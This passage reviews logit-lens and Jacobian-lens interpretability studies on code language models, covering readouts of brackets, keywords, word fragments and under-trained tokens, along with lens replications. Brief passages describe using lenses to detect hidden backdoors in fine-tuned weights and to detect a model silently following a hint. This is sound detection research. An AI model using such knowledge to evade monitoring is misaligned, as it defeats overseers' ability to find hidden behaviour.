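Wu and colleagues also test function calls. They describe Python's built-in `range` as having arguments called `start`, `end` and `step`, but a programmer who calls it writes values, as in `range(0, n)`. They call the argument's name its semantic role and the value its surface form, and they wanted to know whether the model represents the role before it settles on the value.

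They collected 540 arguments from the MBPP programs, leaving out the tests, arguments with uninformative names such as `obj`, and arguments whose value matched their name. Then they applied the lens to the hidden state just before each argument, at the opening bracket or the comma. In the early and middle layers of Llama-2, the role was closer to the hidden state than the value was, while in the final layers the value was closer. They left out Llama-3 because its tokenizer often merges the bracket with the start of the argument, leaving no separate position to inspect.

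Some of these functions are built into Python, but others are defined a few lines earlier in the same program, and the definition includes the argument's name. In those cases the lens might show a word that the model has copied from the text. That explanation doesn't work for the built-in functions, because their definitions are not in the program.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changes the hidden state. In Python, `range(n)` and `range(0, n)` do the same thing, because the start defaults to 0. Wu and colleagues took the 159 calls in MBPP that use the short form. They added a vector to Llama-2's hidden state at layer 17, at the opening bracket. The vector was the unembedding row for "start" minus the row for "end", multiplied by a strength. As they increased the strength, the model wrote the long form more often, in up to 67 per cent of cases.

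This experiment partly answers Barez and colleagues' general objection to the logit lens, that a decoded token may play no part in the computation. The later layers respond to the direction that the lens decodes as "start". Wu and colleagues also doubt that the difference between the rows for "start" and "end" resembles the difference between the values themselves, so the vector probably doesn't just push the model to write `0`. Still, the experiment shows only that the model can use this direction when someone adds it, not that the model normally relies on it.

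For human languages and arithmetic, Wu and colleagues also found that a sentence and its translation, or a sum in digits and the same sum in words, have similar hidden states in the middle layers. They couldn't show this for code because they found that a function and its English specification correspond too loosely for the hidden states to look alike. Their case for code therefore depends on a few kinds of position and the tokens they chose to look for there.

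Wu and colleagues print the top token at every other layer in their examples, and sometimes that token is whitespace. They mention this in passing but don't count how often it happens. Readouts of the same kind of program therefore contain both blanks and meaningful words like "except", and this work doesn't show which is more typical.

### Sorting the readouts by keyword

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a wider range of code, and at every position. It used two models of similar size, CodeLlama 7B (Llama 2 trained much further on code) and Llama 3.1 8B (a general model).

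They illustrate the method with a loop that CodeLlama translates from Java into Rust. Rust writes a range of numbers with two dots, as in `0..10`. At intermediate layers, the logit lens showed `interval`, `range`, `until` and `ten`. None of these is a keyword in Java or Rust, though some belong to Python, Go or Ruby, and all are English words. The correct output here is punctuation, and the readout gives words for its meaning.

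For the main experiment, Kargaran and colleagues took 581 programs from a site of programming exercises, each available in seven languages (C++, Java, Python, C#, JavaScript, PHP and C), which gave 42 directions of translation. Each prompt contained four short code snippets with their translations, followed by the program to translate. The model predicted the translation one token at a time, and they supplied the correct token after each prediction so that an early mistake couldn't affect later predictions.

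They took the ten most probable tokens at each position and layer and looked them up in word lists. One list held English words from a large multilingual dictionary, and the others held the keywords and built-in names of 22 programming languages. They kept only entries that the tokenizer represents as a single token, and removed numbers. A word such as `for` or `return` can belong to both English and several programming languages.

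In the first half of the layers, hardly any of these words had a noticeable probability. Around layer 15 of 32, the probabilities of English words, programming keywords and the expected next token all began to rise sharply. The English words and keywords were more probable at first, but the expected token later passed them, and they declined towards the end. This is much the same order that Wu and colleagues reported for commas and arguments, in a far larger set of positions.

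In CodeLlama, the probability of the expected token grew gradually through the second half of the layers, while in Llama 3.1 it rose slowly and then sharply in the last three layers. Training on code may have made the token readable in earlier layers, but the two models also differ in other ways, including how much text they were trained on.

Probabilities can be tiny even for the top token, so Kargaran and colleagues also recorded the rank of the best-placed word from each list. They scored it as one divided by the rank, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. English words often ranked near the top even in the first half of the layers, where their probabilities were negligible. Programming keywords did so much less often. In Llama 3.1, words shared by English and programming languages reached 0.7 at layer 23. In the final layer, where the expected token ranked first, English words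 and programming keywords each scored about 0.4, between the scores for second and third place.

More tokens matched English than all the programming languages combined. Among the programming languages, the language the model was translating into had the most matches, followed by C++ and C#, while the input language had less influence. The lengths of the word lists may explain some of this. An English dictionary contains far more words than any programming language has keywords, and C++ and C# have some of the longest keyword lists, so random tokens would also match these lists most often. The output language's lead is harder to explain this way.

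Kargaran and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction and might lose the signal they were looking for. It could, for example, replace `until` with the two dots of the Rust code.

A keyword list is of limited use for measuring noise because it omits brackets, operators, blanks and numbers, as well as most variable names and pieces of identifiers. Kargaran and colleagues note that many of the expected tokens are of these kinds. If the top ten at some layer has `return` in second place and brackets and blanks everywhere else, the rank score is 0.5, the same as if the eight tokens below `return` were all sensible words. The opposite error is also possible, because a fragment such as `in` counts as an English word even when the model is about to use it as part of a longer name. The study therefore shows that recognisable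 words are common in the second half of both models, but not how much clutter surrounds them.

### When the right bracket appears

Closing brackets, which the keyword lists omit, are the whole subject of Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*. They studied CodeLlama 7B, with its layers numbered from 0 to 31. Each of their 168 prompts has a comment that describes a line of Python, followed by the line itself without its final brackets:

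```
#print a string 12
print(str(str(12
```

This line needs three closing brackets, and CodeLlama's vocabulary has a single token for `)))`. The comment indicates that the number is complete; without it, the model could reasonably add another digit. Miller and colleagues varied the functions and the depth of nesting, and sorted the prompts by the number of brackets in the correct token.

| Correct token | Prompts | Wrong token for comparison | Accuracy | Layer where the correct token ranks first (median) |
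|---|---|---|---|---|
| `))` | 56 | `)` | 100% | 25 |
| `)))` | 84 | `))` | 76% | final layers |
| `))))` | 28 | `)))` | 100% | final layers |

All the failures came from prompts with nine to eleven open brackets. The prompts that needed four closing brackets had at most eight open ones, which may be why the model did better on them.

For the two-bracket prompts, the correct token typically entered the top ten at layer 18 and reached first place at layer 25. With three or four brackets, it reached first place only at the very end. So although any programmer could easily supply these brackets, they become prominent only in the late-middle layers and after, where one might also look for concepts. Someone looking for the purpose of the line would probably regard a `))` at layer 26 as noise, although it is the right answer. Miller and colleagues tracked the rank of the correct token and don't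 report what occupied the top ten before layer 18.

To find which parts of the model favour the correct token, they compared its logit with that of a wrong token that has one bracket fewer. This works because the hidden state is a sum. If w_right and w_wrong are the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix, then, leaving the normalisation aside,

```
logit difference = (w_right − w_wrong) · h
                 = sum over everything added to h of  (w_right − w_wrong) · update
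```

Each attention or MLP update can thus contribute positively or negatively. An update that raises both logits equally contributes nothing, which is useful here because an update may favour closing brackets in general without helping the model choose the right number of them.

Attention and MLP updates both helped, but attention contributed at least as much as the MLPs, especially with three or four brackets. For two brackets, the largest contributions came from layers 27 and 30. For the two- and three-bracket prompts, the most negative contributions came from MLPs, which suggests that some late layers work against the right answer.

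Attention in each layer is divided among several units called heads, and a few of these had most of the effect on the prediction. Two of them, one in layer 30 and one in layer 27, attended to the function whose brackets had to be closed next, which suggests that both track how many brackets the text has already closed. The head in layer 30 favoured the correct token in all three groups. The head in layer 27 always favoured two brackets, which helped when the line needed two and hurt when it needed three or four.

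Here the logit lens shows a mechanism in more detail than a list of top tokens could, but the evidence is still only about which directions align. Miller and colleagues left it to later work to test whether suppressing the head in layer 27 improves accuracy. Their prompts also use highly artificial code, such as `str(str(str(12)))`.

### Representations of code without the unembedding matrix

Two studies that don't use the unembedding matrix suggest that the model has already worked out much about the code in the first half of its layers, even when the logit lens shows few recognisable words there.

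In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B and a larger model specialised for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using programming problems with solutions in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens of each solution, giving one vector per layer, and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors.

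One kind of pair consisted of a function and a copy with the programmer's chosen names replaced by random strings of two to seven characters. The researchers ran both versions on the original tests to check that they still worked. The other kind consisted of solutions to the same problem in different programming languages. If a layer represents what a program does rather than how it is written, the two programs in either kind of pair should have similar representations there. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen.

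Yin and colleagues also trained a linear classifier at each layer to recognise each token's grammatical role, such as whether it belongs to a loop or a function definition. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a low around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again in the later layers, which prepare valid code as output. They call the layers where similarity is high and accuracy is low "concept layers".

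In Llama 3.1, these concept layers are almost exactly the ones where Kargaran and colleagues found keyword probabilities close to zero. The hidden states seem to contain a good deal of information about what the code does several layers before the logit lens gives any recognisable word a substantial probability. Similarly, in Garcia's counting experiments, a probe recovered information that the logit lens did not show.

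The measures give reason for caution about how exactly the boundaries match. An average over a whole program isn't the same as the hidden state at one position, which is all the lens reads. Yin and colleagues report the raw similarity of matching programs, but unrelated programs may also look alike in those layers. Kargaran and colleagues used a stricter measure that counts how often a program is closer to its own translation than to any other program. On that measure, agreement between languages kept rising through nearly all the layers and averaged about 0.9 just before the last. So the shared representation probably continues past layer 15, even if it is already there at layer 8.

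Yin and colleagues also identified about 12,000 units in Llama 3.1, less than 1 per cent of the total, that matter for all five languages. When they switched these units off, the model solved none of the test problems in any language, whereas it still solved between 8 and 21 per cent with the same number of random units off. The languages evidently share some essential units, although this experiment doesn't show that those units are in the middle layers.

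In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo of Durham University studied a narrower topic, the types of variables. A variable's type specifies what it can hold, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and Python, Java and Go each declare it differently. The researchers searched Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B for attention heads that attend most strongly from a variable's name to its type. Each model had heads that did so for every example in all three languages.

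They then trained probes to identify a variable's type from the hidden state at its name, after these heads had done their work. A probe trained on one programming language usually worked on the others. When they switched the heads off, accuracy fell. The table gives the results for Llama 2, before and after:

| Probe trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on Java | Tested on Go |
|---|---|---|---|
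| Python | 1.00 → 0.55 | 1.00 → 0.65 | 1.00 → 0.35 |
| Java | 1.00 → 0.45 | 1.00 → 0.85 | 1.00 → 0.75 |
| Go | 0.95 → 0.20 | 0.97 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 0.40 |

Transfer between languages was weaker in Pythia, where a probe trained on Go reached only 0.72 on Java. With the heads turned off, probes trained on Java still did well on Java in all three models. North and colleagues suggest that such probes can rely on features specific to one language instead.

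The models may represent types abstractly, but a head that merely copied the word `int` to the variable's position would also produce some transfer, because all three languages spell it the same way. The results cover only variable types, and North and colleagues leave other features, such as function scope and control structures, to future work.

### Whether code is noisier than prose

A limited search found no study that compares how legible the logit lens's readouts are on code and on matched prose in the same model. Wu and colleagues used both code and prose but looked for different tokens in each. Kargaran and colleagues counted words on code but not on prose, and Miller and colleagues followed a single correct token.

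A fair comparison of code with prose would need a rule, fixed in advance, for what counts as noise. The rule would have to cover tokens such as `):`, which don't indicate the program's purpose but may be the correct prediction. The comparison would also need prose in which the next token is about as easy to predict as in the code, since the lens tends to show easy predictions in earlier layers. Finally, it would have to account for the many brackets and spaces in code.

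Readouts on prose are also noisy, so noise in a readout on a Python file is not necessarily due to Python. The common words that Gupta and colleagues found in the early layers came from readouts on Wikipedia passages. When Wu and colleagues ran the multilingual model BLOOM on English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia, most of the top tokens in its intermediate layers were symbols with no clear meaning.

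The closest available comparison between code and prose combines two of these studies. On 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia text, Wu and colleagues found that the early layers of Llama-3 8B gave neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation more probability than chance. After layer 17, the English word was clearly more probable than the Chinese one. On code, in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, keyword probabilities began to rise at around layer 15. One might expect recognisable words to emerge later on code than on prose if code were much harder to read with the lens, but they did not in these studies. However, the two studies measured different things, and neither counted the brackets, blanks and fragments that gave code its reputation for noisy readouts.

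## Why readouts on code fill with punctuation and word fragments

People call at least four different things noise in readouts on code, and two of them are accurate readings of the hidden state. Counting the brackets, blanks and fragments therefore wouldn't by itself show how often the logit lens fails.

| What appears in the readout | Example | Is the readout wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens unrelated to the text | `river` for the sentence about a cheque, in the toy model | Yes |
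| Common filler | `the`, a comma or a space at position after position | Often |
| The syntactic next token | `))` after `print(str(12` | No |
| A fragment of a longer name | `umbers` after `n` in `add_numbers` | No |

One would expect the drift between layers to produce unrelated tokens. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses the logit lens only on the last ten layers, where pieces of romanised words become readable.

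It is less clear whether common filler is an error in the readout. Some of it comes from the lens's bias towards certain tokens, but Gupta and colleagues interpret much of it as the model's own first guess, which would make the readout accurate. Correcting the coordinates doesn't necessarily remove recurring tokens. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) searched for hidden backdoors by decoding the difference between a model's weights before and after extra training. They compared the logit lens with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the vector by a matrix that averages how a change in the hidden state affects present and later outputs. The Jacobian lens gave the backdoor's words a better median rank over the layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it also raised the ranks of the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so it rarely did better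 when they combined the layers.

Both problems occur on prose too, so they don't explain why code in particular would look noisy. More specific possible explanations are structural next tokens, names that need several tokens, badly trained vocabulary entries, and unusual hidden states at delimiters. The evidence is much better for structural next tokens than for unusual hidden states at delimiters.

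### A bracket and a concept in the same vector

Each position has only one hidden state at each layer, so the same vector holds both what the model has computed about the program and its prediction of the next token. In code, the next token is often a bracket, a comma or a line break. As the layers build up that prediction, these tokens rise in the readout and can push a concept down, even if the vector still represents the concept just as strongly.

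Here is an invented example. A model is reading a function that sorts a list, and the next token is a closing bracket. Its hidden state is

```
h = 2b + 1c
```

where b is a direction for closing brackets and c is a direction for sorting. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Leaving out the normalisation, a token's score is twice the part of its row that lies along b, plus the part that lies along c.

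| Token | Row along b | Row along c | Score | Score without the bracket component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `)` | 1.0 | 0 | **2.0** | 0 |
| `))` | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| `):` | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| `,` | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| `sort` | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| `order` | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| `the` | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The bracket direction is only twice as strong as the concept, yet `sort` comes fifth, because the rows of four punctuation tokens all lean the same way. Someone who looks at the top three tokens sees nothing but brackets. The last column gives the scores after subtracting the bracket component:

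```
h' = h − (b · h) b = (2b + c) − 2b = c
```

Now `sort` is first and `order` second, though nothing about the concept has changed.

This is harder in real models, where one has to estimate b and directions overlap, so subtracting the bracket component may also remove part of the concept. Some word will also rank first whatever the state contains. If the state had been 2b plus a little random variation, the subtraction would have put an arbitrary word first, and a hopeful investigator might have found a meaning for it.

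If brackets hide concepts in this way, the brackets in a readout should mostly match the token the model finally predicts. They should also become more common with depth, and sensible words should remain a few places lower in the ranking. The evidence on code broadly fits these predictions. In CodeLlama, Miller and colleagues found that the correct closing brackets ranked first only in the later layers, and Kargaran and colleagues found that English words and keywords ranked above the expected token at first but later fell below it.

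A similar change occurs outside code. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens, describes prompting the model Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens's readouts included `halfway` and `done`, which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, as well as words such as `thoughts`. In the final few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token.

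This explanation works less well for earlier layers. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to factual answers that models gave with at least 95 per cent confidence. The lens's top token settled on the model's final token only after about 85 per cent of the layers. Before that, the two matched in fewer than a quarter of cases. They may match more often on code, because closing brackets are probably easier to predict than facts, but a bracket at layer 10 of 32 isn't necessarily a correct prediction.

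A concept may also disappear from the late layers because the model removes it. Lad and colleagues found "suppression neurons", MLP units that lower the scores of particular tokens and are densest in the last few layers, and suggest that some of these neurons delete features the model no longer needs. Subtracting the bracket component can't recover a deleted concept, because subtraction only helps when the concept is still present and brackets outscore it.

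It is well established that late layers favour the next token, and it is easy to check how often that token is structural in a given program. The claim that a concept survives beneath the next-token prediction is still an inference, because neither of the two studies on code tested it.

### Names and concepts without a token of their own

The unembedding matrix has one row for each vocabulary token, so a single entry in a readout can't display a name or an idea that takes two or more tokens to write. Barez and colleagues give "photoperiodism" as an example of a word that a tokenizer may split, and note that the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens have the same limitation. Both lenses change the vector that reaches the unembedding matrix without adding rows to the matrix. Many programming ideas also take two or more tokens to write, such as "race condition", "binary search" and "off-by-one error".

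There is some evidence that models assemble split words into units. Lad and colleagues compared 16-token sequences whose last four tokens form one word with sequences whose last four don't. In Pythia 2.8B, an attention head in layer 2 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to its last piece. The last piece attended most strongly to the first, which didn't happen in the other sequences. Lad and colleagues call this stage detokenization, since it partly undoes what the tokenizer did.

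If models treat identifiers in the same way, then the hidden state at the last piece of `add_numbers` represents the whole name, which has no row in the unembedding matrix. The lens would print the tokens whose rows are closest to that state, which might include a related word such as `sum` or a piece of the name.

Fragments can also appear before the model writes a name. To write `add_numbers`, it has to start with `add`, so a readout at the preceding position may show `add` even if the model already represents the full name. A fragment that is also a word is easy to misread. If a model detects a race condition, for example, `race` might appear near the top of the readout with nothing to show that it relates to timing.

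If this explanation is right, most fragments in a readout should be able to begin or continue a name or term that makes sense in the program, and a single-token name should give a cleaner readout than a long name in the same place. A fragment that fits nothing in the program needs another explanation.

The limitation is certain because it follows from the shape of the matrix. *Verbalizable Representations* lists it as a shortcoming of the Jacobian lens, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to get around it. It is less certain how much of the clutter on code the limitation explains, which depends on how many of the relevant names and ideas lack a token of their own.

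### Badly trained rows in the unembedding matrix

Some vocabulary entries hardly ever occur in the text a model trains on, so the model never learns useful rows for them. This often happens when the tokenizer was trained on different text from the model. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate pieces it builds longer tokens from. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username TheNitromeFan and TheNitrome, a piece left over from building it.

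Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens. Training lowers the scores of tokens that aren't the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct receive similar updates to their rows of the output matrix, so those rows end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused and looked for other rows close to that average. For models with separate input and output matrices, they looked instead for tokens with very short input vectors, because a token's input vector often shrinks towards zero if the token never occurs in training.

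They then tested the most suspicious 2 per cent of each vocabulary with prompts that should make a model repeat the token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1 per cent on every prompt. The table shows some of the results, along with the share of the whole vocabulary calculated from them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
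| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% | `oreferrer` |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 | 0.17% | `});` with a carriage return |
| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 128 | 0.26% | `ittrLoremipumdolorsitamet…` |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% | `␣ForCanBeConverted` |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% | `$PostalCodesNL` |

Many of these strings come from code. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a programming model, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace several long tokens to a single file that demonstrates how long a Java variable name can be. In GPT-2, even the tab character appears to be untrained, which matters for tab-indented code.

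Under-trained tokens could appear in readouts of earlier layers because the model has not yet suppressed them. Land and Bartolo suggest that the shared direction lets the model suppress all of these tokens at once, with a constant vector in the residual stream that gives them very negative scores. If the model adds that vector only in its later layers, an earlier hidden state lacks it, and the tokens can rank high there. This last step is an inference, because Land and Bartolo studied the matrices and the final outputs rather than the hidden states in between.

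In GPT-2, the final normalisation seems to cause some of the suppression of tokens with long rows in the unembedding matrix. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of these tokens are rare, including under-trained ones. The normalisation adds the same shift to every vector, which lowers a token's score more the longer its row is. The usual logit lens includes this shift, so it lowers these tokens' scores at every layer. A version without normalisation would not, and long rows can produce large scores.

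Under-trained tokens probably account for little of the noise unless the lens strongly favours them. If the ten tokens in a readout were drawn at random from a vocabulary in which 1 per cent of entries were under-trained, about one readout in ten would contain such a token. At 0.1 per cent, it would be about one in a hundred. Much of the evidence on code comes from Llama 2 and its descendant CodeLlama, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 under-trained tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, mostly long words from languages other than English.

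Tokens like `␣ForCanBeConverted` also don't explain a difference between readouts on code and prose. The model uses the same vocabulary for both, so these tokens should turn up in readouts on prose as well. In a readout on code, they may just look like a result of the program.

*MUTANT* (2025) used Land and Bartolo's reference vector to look for undertrained tokens in small Llama models with two tokenizers that shared 90 per cent of their vocabulary. Far fewer tokens were suspected of being undertrained when the tokenizer filled the remaining tenth with multi-word entries instead of more pieces of words. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) reports that in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, some groups of tokens apparently occurred so often in training that they dominate strong directions in the unembedding matrix. An odd token in a readout might therefore come from too much exposure in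 training rather than too little. There seems to be no published count of how often either kind of token appears in lens readouts, so their role remains a conjecture.

### Delimiters in the program itself

Brackets and line breaks in the program might also affect readouts, because models may store unusual information at those positions. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the earlier text they could recover from a single position. They combined a token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reproduce the preceding text from that vector. On Wikipedia articles, this worked best for punctuation and determiners such as "the", and much worse for nouns. The pattern held in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined.

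Razzhigaev and colleagues also removed punctuation from test questions. On a test that scatters facts through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 37.3 to 32.2 per cent and Llama 3 8B's from 38.8 to 35.9 per cent. On multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, both lost only about one percentage point. The researchers take these losses as further evidence that models store context at punctuation marks. This evidence is weaker than the reconstruction results, because deleting commas and full stops also makes text harder to follow, so accuracy could fall even if the marks stored nothing.

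If delimiters in code work like punctuation in prose, a closing bracket or a line break could be a good place to look for a summary of the code before it. That summary could also be hard to read out, because a vector that combines many pieces of context may not align well with any single token's unembedding row. Both possibilities are inferred from prose, and full stops may be a poor guide to closing braces, which often come where the next token is easy to predict.

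Delimiters could also cause noise if rogue dimensions were especially large at them, because the same few tokens would then rank highest whatever the program does. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* describes such an effect in a version of the Jacobian lens that kept only large values. This version seemed to win at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across all the prompts, all of them generic filler. The experimenters traced these tokens to a few entries in GPT-2's hidden states that are known to be extremely large.

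Petrowitsch and colleagues mention that the reference code for fitting a Jacobian lens skips the first 16 positions of each prompt as a precaution. These positions act as attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention whatever they contain, and their hidden states have atypical statistics. Neither this precaution nor the earlier result concerns delimiters in particular. If delimiters in code behaved similarly, readouts at brackets and line breaks would show the same filler in program after program, while readouts at nearby names would vary. For now, this is a reasonable guess about code, supported by measurements on other text and other positions.

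### Telling the causes apart

A single readout rarely shows why it contains punctuation or word fragments, but comparing its top token with three other tokens can narrow down the cause. The easiest comparison is with the actual next token, and nostalgebraist's plots in *interpreting GPT* marked the positions where GPT-2's top guess matched it. The model's final prediction also helps, because the lens may be accurately showing a bracket that the model wrongly predicts. The current token is useful too, because in some models the logit lens often repeats the input.

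The lens's top token can match the actual next token by chance, so the number of matches has to be compared with a baseline. Suppose a closing bracket comes next at 10 of 100 positions, and the lens ranks one first at 50 of the 100. If the lens's brackets were unrelated to the text, they would still be right at about 5 of the 10 positions. Five matches would therefore suggest that the brackets are filler, while ten would suggest that the readout contains some information about the next token, even though it shows a bracket far too often.

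Lower ranks are worth inspecting too. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for people outside the field, cautions that information the model relies on later may not appear as a top-ranked token. In the invented example, `sort` ranked fifth. But in a long list, it is easy to find a word that fits by chance. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a randomly chosen set of 50 tokens has a one in a thousand chance of containing any particular word. If 200 different words would count as a sensible description of the program, the chance that the set contains at least one of them is about 18 per cent for each layer and position. It is therefore better to choose the words in advance and check whether they rank higher on this program than on unrelated ones.

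The next three checks are inferences from the mechanisms above, not established tests for readouts on code.

One method is to average the hidden states at a layer over many positions and subtract this mean from the state of interest before applying the lens. This should remove filler caused by a constant offset, such as `the` in the toy model with four tokens, but not tokens caused by a rotation. Subtracting an average over all kinds of text removes what every hidden state shares. If the average is instead taken over positions just before a closing bracket, the subtraction also removes much of the bracket component, and what is left should be closer to what is specific to this program. But if all the programs in the average sort lists, the subtraction removes sorting as well.

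Shuffling the code can help show whether a readout reflects the program's purpose or its form. Shuffling whole lines leaves most brackets within a line easy to predict, but the program no longer does anything sensible. Correct structural predictions should remain in the readout, while a concept that depends on the whole program should fade. Shuffling individual tokens also destroys the syntax, so filler that still appears probably has little to do with the program. But a word such as `sort` may survive either kind of shuffling if it is part of a name in the code, and a model may process scrambled code in unusual ways.

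Renaming identifiers can help show whether the model copied a word in the readout from a name. One could rename `sort_list` to a random string, as Yin and colleagues did with names in their comparison of hidden states, and see whether `sort` still appears. If it does, the model didn't just copy it from the name. Random strings usually split into several tokens, though, so they may add fragments of their own. To test whether long names cause the fragments, one could instead replace them with ordinary single-token words, without changing the program's behaviour, and compare readouts at matching positions, such as the bracket after a function's name.

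## Replications, failures and theories of the Jacobian lens

The tuned lens corrects the coordinates of a middle layer but tends to skip ahead to the answer. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations*, to correct the coordinates without skipping ahead. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here, each slope is how much one number in a final hidden state changes when one number in an earlier hidden state changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many prompts and positions, then puts the average in front of the logit lens:

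```
J_ℓ = average of  ∂h_final,t' / ∂h_ℓ,t   over prompts and over positions t and t' ≥ t

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · norm( J_ℓ h_ℓ ) )
```

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. Because t' can come well after t, the J-lens also favours words the model may write later. Anthropic reported that the J-lens found intermediate concepts better than either older lens. Tests by others on open models have given mixed results, and almost none involved program code.

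### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

Anthropic asked an outside researcher for a public review of the work. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. The reviewer and two colleagues averaged the slopes over 25 passages of 128 tokens from the Pile, leaving out the first four positions of each because the hidden states there were unusually large.

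The replication tested whether the lens ranked known intermediate concepts highly, and whether swapping one concept's direction for another's changed the model's answer. A concept's direction at layer ℓ is its token's row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by J_ℓ. The results replicated for foreign-language prompts, where the lens should show English words, and for misspelled words, where it should show the correct spelling. Scores were poor when the target was the unstated theme of a passage. The reviewer still counts this as a success, because the test accepted only one word and related words ranked well. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model than Anthropic's.

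Results on two-step questions were ambiguous. Swapping the intermediate concept changed some answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. If both words share a general "Frenchness", then `France` in a readout doesn't show that the model identified the country as a separate step.

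The reviewer finds Anthropic's evidence comparing the J-lens with the logit lens persuasive, but thinks both lenses work. When Anthropic restricted the J-lens to the effect on a single output position, it did only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests, so most of the measured gain came from including later outputs. In the reviewer's example, "Michael Jordan", the model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. Code might benefit even more, because the token after a function's name is usually a bracket, while a word for what the function does may come several lines later. The replication didn't evaluate the lens on code, so this is only an inference.

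Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and the replication also found these in J-lens readouts of ambiguous sentences, puns and lines of verse. They appeared more at punctuation than elsewhere, and in Wikipedia text most strongly at paragraph breaks. A line break can therefore have a readout that describes the passage around it. When the researchers pushed the hidden state away from these tokens, Qwen recognised puns and rhymes less often, but the researchers used two hand-picked prompts of each kind, and removing the tokens' directions had little effect. A follow-up, *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens*, reports that such tokens generally appear between about 30 and 90 per cent of the way through the model.

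The reviewer expects the J-lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but to give many false positives. A commenter on the review had tested it as a detector on Qwen2.5-7B, using cases where the model had silently followed a hint. The detector scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs without the hidden behaviour, the detector scored 0.591. The commenter calls this chance, but the reported interval, 0.532 to 0.659, is entirely above 0.5.

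### The failure on GPT-2

A replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) failed. For 60 new prompts, the experimenters recorded the rank each lens gave to the token that GPT-2 finally predicted. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers they tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in the early layers, while the logit lens's median stayed between 1 and 43. Random guessing would give a median of about 25,000.

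The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on the next five tokens, where accounting for later outputs should have helped. At layer 9, the gap was about 8 to 9 nats, so the J-lens gave those tokens thousands of times less probability than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the two lenses practically tied at one of 23 layers, and the J-lens did worse at the rest.

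The experiment is also useful for two ways in which a lens can appear to work when it doesn't.

A lens can get a good rank score by favouring common tokens. The constant shift in GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the text. The experimenters found a correlation of 0.656 between this bonus and the log of the token's frequency. A lens that extracts nothing from the hidden state can therefore still put commas and spaces near the top, and it scores fairly well because those tokens are often correct.

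Without the bonus, the logit lens's median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so this bias doesn't explain its failure. But the logit lens's rank of 43 may mean little, because it depended heavily on the bonus.

This problem is likely to be worse on code. On Hugging Face's short Python function, a lens that always listed whitespace, punctuation and operators first would get a good rank at more than half of the positions without decoding anything about the program. A fair test needs to compare the lens with a baseline that ranks tokens by their frequency in code.

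The other false success was the version that kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in J_ℓ. It beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its readouts were all filler. The entries it kept belonged to two of GPT-2's rogue dimensions. If a few huge numbers dominate both the matrix and the hidden state, their product points in much the same direction whatever the text is. The readout is then the same filler every time, which still gets a good rank score. Counting the distinct top tokens revealed the problem, as there were only nine.

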